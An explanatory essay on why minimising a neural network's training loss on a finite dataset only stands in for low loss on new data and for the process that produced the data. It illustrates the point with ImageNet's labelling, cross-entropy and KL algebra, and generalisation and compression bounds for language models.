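# Why a neural network minimising loss on a limited dataset is optimising a proxy for the data-generating process

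## What are the dataset, the distribution and the process behind them?

Machine learning fits a mathematical function to examples so that the function gives useful outputs on new cases. A neural network is one such function, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large network has billions of them. Training changes the parameters until the network's average error on a set of examples is low. But the network's makers seldom care about those particular examples. They want low error on examples nobody has collected yet, and often they have the stronger aim of capturing whatever produced the examples. The average error on the set is a proxy for both aims. How good a proxy it is depends on how the finite set of examples relates to the probabilities behind it, and on how those probabilities relate to the world.

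### From a scene to a labelled photograph

ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by human workers, shows these relations well because researchers have examined its construction so many times. Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in their machine learning textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, that "ImageNet" usually refers to the version from a 2012 competition. That version has 1,000 categories, 118 of them dog breeds, and the task is to predict a photograph's category from its pixels.

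*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the photographs got their labels. ImageNet's creators took category names from WordNet, a database of English nouns, and typed them into several search engines. They also searched for related terms, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet". Every image a search returned became a candidate for that category. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, then saw a grid of candidates for one category and ticked the images that contained such an object. The creators kept the images that a convincing majority of workers ticked. The workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other 999 categories were.

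That whole chain is the *data-generating process*, the mechanism in the world that produces the data. It includes how dogs look, how light falls on them, who owns a camera, which pictures people upload, how a search engine ranks them and what a hurried worker will accept as a whippet. The makers of a network want it to learn some of this, but not all. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, used trained annotators to relabel 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the thousand categories. The researchers traced one picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and established that the snake was a sidewinder. The process produced that label even though it is wrong, and a network that reproduces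 it scores better than one that answers "sidewinder".

If the process kept running, it would produce some pairs of photograph and label often and others rarely. The *population distribution*, $P$, gives the probability of each pair. $P$ depends on how the data are collected, so different search engines or stricter workers would change it even if dogs themselves stayed the same.

The *dataset* is a finite list of $n$ pairs, $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where $x$ is a photograph and $y$ its label. Its own distribution, the *empirical distribution*, puts weight $1/n$ on each pair and none on anything else. A whippet photographed the day after collection ended has some small probability under $P$ but none under the empirical distribution. More data does not change this much. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that even a hundred million images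 are a vanishing fraction of the possible images at megapixel resolution.

### Loss, and how training lowers it

A *loss function* gives a number for how bad an output is when the right answer is known. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Write $f$ for the function that a network computes at its current parameter settings. The *training loss* is the average over the dataset,

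$$R_S[f] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i),$$

and the *population loss* is the expected loss on a fresh pair from $P$,

$$R[f] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\text{loss}(f(x), y)].$$

Learning theory calls them the empirical risk and the true risk. Their difference, $R[f] - R_S[f]$, is the *generalisation gap*, and so, trivially,

$$R[f] = R_S[f] + (R[f] - R_S[f]).$$

Hardt and Recht call this a tautology worth remembering, since it splits the job into lowering the training loss and keeping the gap small. Neither is enough alone. For example, a function that outputs "pier" for every photograph has almost no gap, because with a thousand equally common categories it is wrong about 999 times in 1,000 on both training and new photographs.

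*Gradient descent* does the first half of the job. The gradient of the training loss is a list with one entry for each parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving every parameter a little way against its entry lowers the loss, provided the step is small enough. In symbols, with $w$ for the parameters and $\alpha$ for the step size,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,\nabla R_S(w_t).$$

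Computing the gradient over a million photographs for each step would be slow, so engineers use *stochastic* gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from one randomly chosen example or a small batch. One pass through the whole dataset is an *epoch*, and training often runs for many epochs.

Gradient descent can't usefully minimise the zero-one loss. A tiny change to one parameter almost never flips a label, so the number of mistakes stays the same and the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Engineers therefore use a smoother loss, usually *cross-entropy* for classification. The network outputs a probability for each label, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. A probability of 0.9 on the right label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

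Minimising cross-entropy instead of the number of errors already substitutes one aim for another, before any question of limited data comes up, and the two aims can favour different networks. Suppose two networks sort ten photographs into cats and dogs. The first gives the right answer probability 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten correct, with an average cross-entropy of 0.51. The second gives the right answer probability 0.99 for nine photographs and 0.1 for the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its average cross-entropy is only 0.24. Training on cross-entropy therefore favours the network that makes more mistakes. That is a fault if only the number of errors matters, but someone who needs calibrated odds may well prefer the second network too.

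### Why the training loss is a proxy

A *proxy* here is a quantity we can measure and reduce in place of the one we want to reduce. We want a low population loss, but nobody can compute it because it is an average weighted by unknown probabilities. Hardt and Recht suggest trying to imagine the probability density over all images labelled "cat". Writing down that density seems no easier than the original problem of recognising cats. The training loss serves as the proxy because computing it requires only the dataset and the network. Hardt and Recht trace this substitution to early work on pattern recognition, when Highleyman proposed approximating the population loss, or risk, by its sample average. In their view, machine learning as people now know it grew out of that step.

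If a function is chosen without looking at the data, its average loss on a random sample is an estimate of its average loss over the whole distribution, with no tendency to be too high or too low. The average height of a random group of people estimates the average height of the population in the same way. But training selects a function for its low loss on the sample, so that loss tends to make the function look better than it is. Dive into Deep Learning compares two students who prepare for an exam using past papers. Ellie memorises every past answer, while Irene learns the patterns and gets 90% on any paper, old or new. If the exam repeats old questions, Ellie scores 100% and, judged on that exam alone, looks like the better student.

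The two losses can also have their minimums at different parameter values. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* plots a one-parameter example in which the minimum of the empirical risk is close to the minimum of the risk but not at the same point, so an optimiser that minimises the empirical risk perfectly would still miss the minimum of the risk.

The standard remedy is to keep some data back. Engineers split their examples into *training data*, which they use to set the parameters, *validation data*, which help them choose between networks or decide when to stop, and *test data*, which they use to estimate the population loss of the finished network. Because the parameters never depended on the test photographs, the average loss on them is again an unbiased estimate. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes early stopping, a common use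 of validation data in which engineers check the validation error after each epoch and end training once it has failed to improve for several epochs in a row.

In practice, researchers don't always keep test data separate from model development. Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, observes that machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet, where statisticians would have locked them in a vault. Most ImageNet papers report accuracy on the official validation set. Each time somebody keeps a design because it did well on those photographs, the reported accuracy becomes a slightly more optimistic estimate of how the model would do on new ones.

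### Independent draws from one fixed distribution

Even an untouched test set estimates the population loss only under the assumption that its examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). *Independent* means that the examples already drawn don't affect which are drawn next. *Identically distributed* means that they all come from the same fixed $P$. Repeatedly picking a voter uniformly at random, each time from the complete register, would satisfy both conditions. Hardly anyone collects data this way, and even in a survey of voters, some people cannot be reached and some refuse to answer.

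Independence fails when photographs come in clusters. People take several shots of the same dog, and websites copy each other's pictures. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports 831 ImageNet training images that exactly duplicate validation images, along with a large collection of near-duplicates: crops, resized copies, other frames from the same photo shoot. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular sets of tiny images, *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) puts the share of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set at 3.3% and 10%. Clusters mean that a dataset holds less information than its size suggests. When they straddle the split, they also let a network score on "new" photographs by remembering old ones. (The 831 exact copies work the other way, oddly enough. Each carries a different label in the two sets, so a network that memorised the training label would get the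 validation image wrong.)

The data can just as easily fail to come from a single distribution. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that ImageNet's validation photographs all come from the photo-sharing site Flickr and its training photographs do not, so the two sets were not quite drawn from one $P$. The distribution also changes over time, since phones and cars no longer look as they did in 2012.

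Then there is selection. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, borrow a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that shows how much harm a little of it can do. Take a population of $N$ items and any sample of $n$ of them, random or not. For a given network, the difference between its average error on the population and on the sample has size

$$|\rho|\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\;\sigma,$$

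where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error across the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between an item's error and its being in the sample. Suppose there are 100 million photographs, a million of them in the sample, and the network gets a fifth of the whole population wrong, which makes $\sigma$ equal to 0.4. Random sampling would typically keep $\rho$ near one ten-thousandth, and the two error rates would differ by about 0.04 percentage points. If easy pictures are slightly likelier to get in, so that the correlation is one hundredth in size, the difference is about 4 points. ImageNet's rule that workers must agree on a picture could plausibly have this effect, since clear pictures win agreement more readily.

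Höltgen and Williamson also object, more basically, that there is no true $P$ for the data to come from. If only three loan applicants in a whole population share some detailed and favourable profile, and two of them happen to default, the default rate for that profile is two thirds. Nobody would want a lender to learn that number as the true probability of default, and it would change as soon as a fourth such person applied. They propose to speak only of finite populations, with some members in the training set and others outside it, and they prove that much of classical learning theory still holds in this setting.

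The complaint applies strongly to photographs, where nearly every exact arrangement of pixels occurs only once and so has no frequency of labels to discover. But the original problem remains, because in their version a network can still do well on the members it has seen and badly on the rest. So $P$ is probably best treated as an idealisation of what the process would keep producing if nothing about it changed, and the less stable the process is, the less we should trust it.

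### Three gaps

Between a low training loss and what the makers wanted there are, then, three separate places where things can go wrong.

One gap is between the sample and the distribution. The network fits the photographs in the dataset but does worse on others from the same source. This difference in performance is called the generalisation gap, and held-out data can reveal it.

There is another gap between the distribution and the process. A network might predict labels under $P$ very well without representing how the photographs and labels came about, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. Tsipras and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked people to name the main object in pictures that contained several. In 650 of 2,156 such pictures, most annotators chose something other than the ImageNet label, yet networks still predicted the ImageNet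 label far more often than chance. Pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a military uniform more prominently than the helmet, but pictures labelled "military uniform" seldom contain the helmet. A network can use that regularity to predict the label correctly without identifying which object matters in the scene. The search query is part of the process, so the network has arguably learned something about the process, but only through a trace that the query left in the data. Held-out photographs from the same collection carry the same trace, so they cannot show whether a network has learned the process or only the trace.

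The last gap is *between the conditions of training and the conditions of use*. A network used in a phone might receive pictures that are blurred, badly framed and years newer than anything in the dataset. The distribution has then changed, so the population loss under the old $P$, even if someone could compute it exactly, would not measure how well the network does on the new pictures. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) offers no effective cure for the smaller shift between ImageNet's own training and evaluation sets, and suggests that it might even count as a feature, because training data and real deployment data are never identically distributed.

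## What does minimising training loss aim at?

The gap between the sample and the distribution is already present in the objective and is not specific to neural networks. When the loss is cross-entropy, a few lines of algebra show which distribution the objective targets. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) criticises many accounts of language models for using one letter for three things: the unknown distribution of the language, the frequencies in the collected text, and the probabilities that a network outputs. Here $P$ is still the population distribution, $\hat P$ is the empirical distribution, and $Q$ is the model, meaning the probabilities a network gives at its current parameters.

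### The cross-entropy identity

Start with a model that has only one thing to predict, such as the next word after some fixed phrase. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the words that followed the phrase in the dataset. The training loss is the average of $-\log Q(x_i)$. A word that occurs several times contributes the same term several times, so we can sum over distinct words and weight each by its frequency:

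$$R_S[Q] = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log Q(x_i) = -\sum_x \hat P(x)\log Q(x).$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_x \hat P(x)\log \hat P(x)$ splits this into two parts:

$$R_S[Q] = \underbrace{-\sum_x \hat P(x)\log \hat P(x)}_{H(\hat P)} + \underbrace{\sum_x \hat P(x)\log\frac{\hat P(x)}{Q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

The first part is the *entropy* of $\hat P$, the average loss of a forecaster who knows the distribution exactly. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero.

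The second part is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) from $\hat P$ to $Q$, the extra loss from forecasting with $Q$ when outcomes follow $\hat P$. It is never negative, because $\log t$ never exceeds $t-1$, and putting $t = Q(x)/\hat P(x)$ and averaging over $\hat P$ gives $-\mathrm{KL} \le \sum_x Q(x) - 1 \le 0$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping them usually changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

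Training changes $Q$ but not the dataset, so $H(\hat P)$ is constant, and lowering the training loss lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,Q)$ by the same amount. If $Q$ can be any distribution, the minimum is at $Q = \hat P$, so the model with the lowest possible training loss is one that returns the dataset's own frequencies.

The same algebra works for the population loss, with $P$ in place of $\hat P$:

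$$R[Q] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

*Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) uses this version to show that $H(P)$ is the lowest population loss any model can reach, and that only $Q = P$ reaches it. Cross-entropy is therefore a good loss for learning the true probabilities. The problem comes entirely from using the empirical distribution $\hat{P}$ in place of $P$. We accept this substitution because, as *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ gives an objective that we can evaluate from samples alone. The reverse direction, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, would require the true probability of whatever the model produces.

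### Three words and ten draws

Suppose only three words can follow the phrase, with true probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A sample of ten draws contains the first word six times, the second four times and the third not at all. The third word is missing from about 11% of samples of this size, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$.

The fitted frequencies are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. On the sample they score

$$0.6\ln\tfrac{1}{0.6} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{1}{0.4} = 0.673 \text{ nats},$$

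which is the entropy of $\hat P$. The true distribution scores

$$0.6\ln\tfrac{1}{0.5} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{1}{0.3} = 0.897 \text{ nats}.$$

The difference, 0.224, is $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)$. Anyone choosing between the two by training loss would throw the true distribution away.

In new data, the third word appears a fifth of the time, but the fitted model gives it probability zero. Minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so the population loss is infinite. An old remedy is to add one to each count before dividing. The counts become 7, 5 and 1, so the third word gets a probability of 1/13, or about 0.077.

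| Model | Probabilities | Training loss | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted frequencies | 0.600, 0.400, 0 | 0.673 | infinite |
| One added to each count | 0.538, 0.385, 0.077 | 0.754 | 1.109 |
| True distribution | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.897 | 1.030 |

Adding one raises the training loss by 0.08 and brings the population loss to within 0.08 of its lowest possible value. In this sample, ranking the three models by training loss gives the reverse of ranking them by population loss.

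The infinite penalty for one missing word depends on the choice of loss. Ermon and Grover, in *Deep Generative Models*, point out that the logarithm gives heavy weight to outcomes with a near-zero predicted probability. Under the zero-one loss, the fitted model would do as well here as $P$ itself, because the best guess under both is the first word, which is wrong half the time. We know the floor of 1.030 only because we made up $P$. With real data $H(P)$ is unknown, so, as Ermon and Grover also note, we can compare two models on held-out data but can't tell how far either is from the best possible.

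A real network would not output an exact zero. Its last step is usually the *softmax*, which exponentiates a score for each word and divides by the total, so every word gets some probability. For linear models, *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) shows that finite weights always leave the training loss above the entropy floor, and that the loss can approach the floor only as the weights grow without limit. The gradient keeps pushing the weights to grow, and this can make the population loss much worse even though no probability reaches zero. If the first two words stay in the ratio 6 to 4 while the third word's probability falls from 1% to one in a million, the training loss improves from 0.683 to 0.673, but the population loss rises from 1.46 to 3.29.

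### The same minimum in a real dataset

When there are many contexts, the calculation repeats for each of them. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves that the cross-entropy minimiser for a given context is the histogram of the outcomes that followed it in the data. If a context occurs only once, the histogram has a single bar. Nearly every photograph in ImageNet is such a context, so the unrestricted minimum puts probability 1 on the recorded label of each training photograph, including "Saharan horned viper" for the sidewinder from Utah. What the function outputs for any other photograph makes no difference to the training loss, because the sum has no term for it. (The same is true of image generators trained by maximum likelihood, whose free minimiser, as Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, notes, is again the empirical distribution.)

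The minimum is just as strange for text. Aboulalaâ describes how engineers join articles into one long stream of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and cut the stream into blocks of, say, 4,096 tokens. Suppose there are a billion blocks, all different. Then $\hat P$ gives each a probability of one in a billion, and its entropy is $\ln 10^9$, or 20.7 nats per block, which is about 0.005 nats per token. A model that reached this minimum would incur nearly all of its loss on the first few tokens, before they identified the block. It would then give each remaining token a probability of 1. It would give any text outside the collection a probability of zero.

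Adding one to each count no longer helps at this scale. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows $10^{40}$ sequences of ten tokens. A sequence that occurred once in the data would have a count of 2, and every unseen sequence, including gibberish, would have a count of 1. If the data contained a trillion different sequences, each occurring once, together they would get about two parts in $10^{28}$ of the total probability.

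Aboulalaâ answers that a network turns each context into a list of numbers instead of treating contexts as separate entries in a table. Contexts with similar continuations get similar lists, so an observation in one context also changes the predictions in others that never occurred. This is why training a network makes sense even when the frequencies are already available. But the objective does not require this sharing. The sharing comes from the family of functions that the network can compute and from how training searches that family, and a network flexible enough to undo it can reach a lower training loss by doing so.

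### Why the training loss is optimistic at its minimum

If 1,000 programs guess at random how 100 coin tosses will fall, most will get about 50 right, but the best will typically get about 66. On another 100 tosses, that program will get about 50 right, because it learned nothing from the first 100. Its first score was too high because we used the same tosses to choose the program and to measure how good it was.

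Training does this on a much larger scale. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University express the training loss of a model $f$ as its population loss plus a deviation, $R_S[f] = R[f] + \gamma(f)$. For a model fixed in advance, the deviation averages zero. But minimising the sum favours both a low population loss and a deviation that happens to be negative on this sample, so the selected model tends to have both.

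A short argument makes this precise. Let $\hat f$ be the model with the lowest training loss in some family, and $f^\circ$ the one with the lowest population loss. Then, averaging over possible datasets,

$$\mathbb{E}\,R_S[\hat f] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,R_S[f^\circ] \;=\; R[f^\circ] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,R[\hat f].$$

The first step holds because $\hat f$ has the lowest training loss on every dataset. The equality holds because $f^\circ$ does not depend on the dataset, and the last step holds because no member of the family has a lower population loss than $f^\circ$. So the selected model's training loss is on average too low even as an estimate of the best model's population loss, and the selected model's own population loss is no lower than the best model's.

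In a toy example from the Carnegie Mellon notes, twenty numbers are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 7 and variance 1, and a single constant is used to predict them all under squared error. Always guessing 7 gives an expected loss of 1 on both the sample and new numbers. Guessing the sample mean gives an expected loss of 0.95 on the sample and 1.05 on new numbers. Fitting one constant to twenty points therefore creates a gap of 0.1 between the two losses, and the notes stress that this gap is larger for more flexible models.

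In the three-word example, the training loss of 0.673 was 0.357 below 1.030, the lowest average loss possible on new data. About 0.13 of this gap was luck: the sample happened to lack the rarest word, so even the true distribution had a low loss on it. The other 0.22 came from fitting. Luck averages out over many samples, since some are harder than usual, but the part from fitting is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so it can't cancel out. The average training loss of the fitted frequencies over all possible samples of ten is therefore 0.917, still well below 1.030.

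The law of large numbers doesn't automatically make the training loss a good estimate of the expected loss on new data, even though the training loss is an average over many examples. Schmidt (2025), in *Testing for Overfitting*, explains why. If the model is fixed, its losses on successive examples are independent draws of one random quantity, so their average converges to the expected loss. A trained model, however, depends on the entire dataset. Changing one example would change the network and with it the losses on all the others, so the losses are no longer independent. Held-out data avoid this problem only as long as nobody uses them to choose the model, and Schmidt sees little difference in this respect between tuning settings on validation data and gradient descent. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) bounds the expected gap between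 training loss and loss on new data in terms of how much information the weights carry about the training set.

If a run goes through its data only once, the loss on each new batch, computed before that batch has changed the parameters, is an unbiased estimate of the network's population loss at that moment, even though the batch is training data. This assumes independent examples, so copies of earlier text in the batch would bias the estimate. From the second epoch on, the network has already trained on every example, so the loss is again biased downwards.

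### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

A trained network can fall short of the best possible population loss for reasons other than a small dataset. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separate the reasons by comparing four functions. Let $f^*$ have the lowest population loss of all functions, and let $f^\circ$ and $\hat f$ be, as before, the best members of the family by population loss and by training loss. Let $\tilde f$ be the function that the training run actually returns. Then

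$$R[\tilde f] - R[f^*] = \underbrace{R[f^\circ] - R[f^*]}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R[\hat f] - R[f^\circ]}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R[\tilde f] - R[\hat f]}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Bottou and Bousquet average each term over possible datasets, but the split also works for a single dataset. *Approximation error* is the extra population loss from using a family that doesn't contain the best function. *Estimation error* is the extra population loss from minimising the training loss instead of the population loss, and it comes from the limited dataset. *Optimisation error* is the effect of not finding the exact minimum of the training loss.

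Suppose a family of models for the three words must give the second and third the same probability. This restriction is false, since their true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. The best model in the family has probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and a population loss of 1.040, so the approximation error is 0.010. On the sample with counts 6, 4 and 0, the model in the family with the lowest training loss has probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Its population loss is 1.060, so the estimation error is 0.020. It does better on new data than either the fitted frequencies or the add-one model, although its training loss of 0.950 is much higher than theirs. The false restriction helps because occurrences of the second word in the sample also raise the probability of the third.

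Now suppose that training starts from equal probabilities and lowers the shared value step by step from 0.333 towards 0.2, but stops at 0.22. The training loss is slightly above its minimum, at 0.954, but the population loss is only 1.047. The optimisation error is *minus* 0.013. It can be negative because the goal is a low population loss, and training can pass through values that have a lower population loss than the value that minimises the training loss. Bottou and Bousquet make the related point that there is no need to minimise the training loss with great accuracy, because it is only an approximation.

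A larger family lowers the approximation error and tends to raise the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error but not the approximation error. With a thousand draws, the unrestricted frequencies would typically be about 0.001 above the floor, while the family with the false restriction would stay at least 0.010 above it with any number of draws. Bottou and Bousquet find that when computing time is limited, it can be better to process many examples roughly than a few precisely. In their analysis of linearly parametrised models, stochastic gradient descent is among the worst methods for minimising the training loss but among the best for reaching a low population loss in a given time.

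With enough data, the estimation error should disappear. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) proves that, as the sample grows, the language model with the highest likelihood converges to the member of its family closest to $P$ in KL divergence. The proof assumes that training finds the global optimum, so the paper warns that the result applies to the best model one could find, not necessarily the one a particular run returns. For deep networks trained by gradient descent, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* that the excess population loss under squared error shrinks at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. But the network must be very wide. In a typical case, the excess loss falls as the inverse square root of the number of examples, while the required width grows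 as that number to the power 2.5. A million examples would therefore require at least $10^{15}$ units in every layer, far more than any existing network has.

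## How much data is needed before training loss can be trusted?

The more functions training can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them fits the sample by luck. With enough examples, it is unlikely that any of them has a training loss far below its population loss. Learning theorists try to quantify how many examples are enough and how large the gap can be.

### Counting the functions

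Start with a single classifier that somebody fixed before looking at the data. Its zero-one loss on each example is 0 or 1, so its training error behaves like the share of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that this share lands more than $\epsilon$ away from the true error:

$$\Pr\big(|R_S[f]-R[f]|>\epsilon\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

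Now let training choose among $M$ classifiers. We don't know in advance which one it will pick, so we want all $M$ to have small gaps at once. The chance that at least one of them strays is no larger than the sum of the separate chances, $2Me^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every gap is at most

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

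The bound covers all the classifiers together, so it holds however training chooses among them. With 50,000 examples, a million classifiers and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points of error. For a single classifier it would be 0.006, so having a million times as many classifiers only about doubles the bound. Halving the bound takes roughly four times the data.

Although the bound depends on $M$ only through its logarithm, it is still too large to be useful for a typical neural network trained on 50,000 examples. A small network with 1,649,402 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{52{,}780{,}864}$ possible settings. Then $\ln M$ is about 36.6 million, and the bound on the same 50,000 examples is about 19. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is *vacuous*, meaning it is no better than what we could have stated without any data. It would take about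 18 million examples to bring the bound below 1, and about 1.8 billion to bring it down to 0.1.

### Capacity, and why some restriction is unavoidable

If parameters can take any real value, $M$ is infinite even for very simple classifiers. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of judging whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and a simple classifier draws a straight line and calls everything on one side good. There are infinitely many lines, but two lines that divide the sampled mangoes in the same way make the same mistakes on them. Lines can divide 50,000 mangoes in at most about 2.5 billion ways, out of $2^{50{,}000}$ conceivable labellings. A more careful version of the counting argument compares the sample with a second, imaginary one, and can use counts like this in place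 of $M$.

The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For lines in the plane it is 3. A line can produce all eight labellings of three points in a triangle, but no arrangement of four points allows every labelling. For example, no line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two. Polynomial curves of unlimited degree have an infinite VC dimension.

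A class of functions has *uniform convergence* if, for any margin and confidence level, there is a sample size at which, with that confidence, the gap between training loss and population loss is below the margin for every function in the class at once. The same sample size must work for every population distribution. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the central theorem of the classical theory is that a class has this property exactly when its capacity is finite. For two labels, capacity means the VC dimension, and the data needed grows roughly in proportion to it. In neural networks the VC dimension rises with the number of weights, so these bounds are also vacuous for large networks.

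*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels on the actual training inputs. Each input is labelled by a fair coin toss, and the score is the agreement achieved by the best-fitting function in the class, averaged over many sets of tosses. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For classification, the training error underestimates the error on new data by at most about this score, plus a small allowance for an unlucky sample. But large networks can fit even random labels, so their score is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous again.

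Even a cleverer learner needs some restriction. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs, each labelled yes or no, and the learner has the right labels for 50 of them. The other 50 could be labelled in any of $2^{50}$ ways. Whatever the learner guesses for an unseen input, half of those labellings contradict it. Averaged over all of them, every learner is therefore wrong on half of the unseen inputs, and one that beats chance on some labellings must do worse than chance on others. This is a simple form of the *no-free-lunch theorem*.

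Sterkenburg and colleagues draw the usual lesson that every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Learning is still possible despite the theorem, because nobody supposes that real-world labels are as random as coin tosses. But we can't say how much data is enough until we specify what kind of regularity we expect.

### Bounds from compression

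One way to build in such an expectation is to treat the functions unequally. Before looking at the data, give each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and let its own guarantee fail with probability $\delta P(h)$ instead of $\delta/M$. The same derivation, for gaps in the harmful direction only, then gives

$$R[h]\;\le\;R_S[h]+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

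where $\Delta$ is the range of the loss. If we fix a compression scheme in advance, a function whose compressed file is $L$ bits long can have the weight $2^{-L}$, so $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $L\ln 2$. If the network with 1,649,402 parameters compressed to 8,000 bits, its bound would fall from 19 to 0.24. The number of parameters no longer matters, only the length of the file.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this formula to compute the first bounds for language models that beat random guessing. They counted whole documents as the independent examples because neighbouring words depend on each other. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so they capped it by mixing the model's predictions with a little uniform guessing. To make the file short, they let the parameters vary only within a small random subspace when training a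 124-million-parameter network with GPT-2's architecture.

The resulting bound for the compressed model was 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for random guessing. But the model was too weak to be useful, with a loss of 10.53 on held-out text and often ungrammatical output. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave a far better model, with a held-out loss of 4.35, but its bound of 70.76 was vacuous.

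Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained bounds for usable models by counting tokens instead of documents. Because there are vastly more tokens, the bound can remain informative with a much larger compressed model file. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, rounded to 2 bits per parameter and scored on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound was 4.28 bits per token at 7 billion parameters and 6.39 at 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing.

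Tokens aren't independent, however, so the proof bounds the average loss only when the contexts stay exactly as they are in the data and the next token is drawn again. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to guess even in a familiar context, so a model can't achieve such a bound just by repeating what followed that context in the data. That is a fair reply, but the bound still doesn't cover new contexts.

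Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Their bound on the generalisation gap is typically about 1.8 nats per token. For comparison, the training loss is about 2, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11. They note that the actual gap in such models tends to be extremely small. Most of the 1.8 comes from one term, the model's compressed size per training token multiplied by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. This term is about 1.2 nats if each parameter takes 3 bits.

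A shorter file would shrink that term. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training run instead of the parameters. A student model generates candidate texts, and a teacher trained on real data picks which of them the student trains on next. The list of picks is enough to repeat the run and rebuild the student, and each pick takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. At 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about one bit per parameter, which would cut the 1.2 nats to about 0.4. The number of bits per parameter also falls as models grow, so the guarantee improves with scale. However, the guarantee applies only to the student, not to the teacher that trained on the real data.

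In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compute a signal of the generalisation gap from training data alone. They split a training set into blocks and record the loss on each block using a network trained only on earlier blocks. The *prequential regret* is the sum of these losses minus the final network's loss on the same examples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its correlation with the generalisation gap was above 0.9.

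### Training on each text once

A builder of large language models might object that most of this doesn't apply to them, because their models usually train on most of their text only once. As explained earlier, the loss on each fresh batch is then an unbiased estimate of the population loss, and the same holds for its gradient. A single-pass run is therefore stochastic gradient descent on the population loss itself, rather than on an average over a fixed list.

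This objection is right when the examples are independent. An engineer can then trust the losses on fresh batches without knowing the network's capacity, and the finite-sample gap that the bounds try to limit nearly vanishes. But the batches may not be entirely fresh. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, points out that training sets contain natural duplicates, as well as good texts that engineers repeat on purpose.

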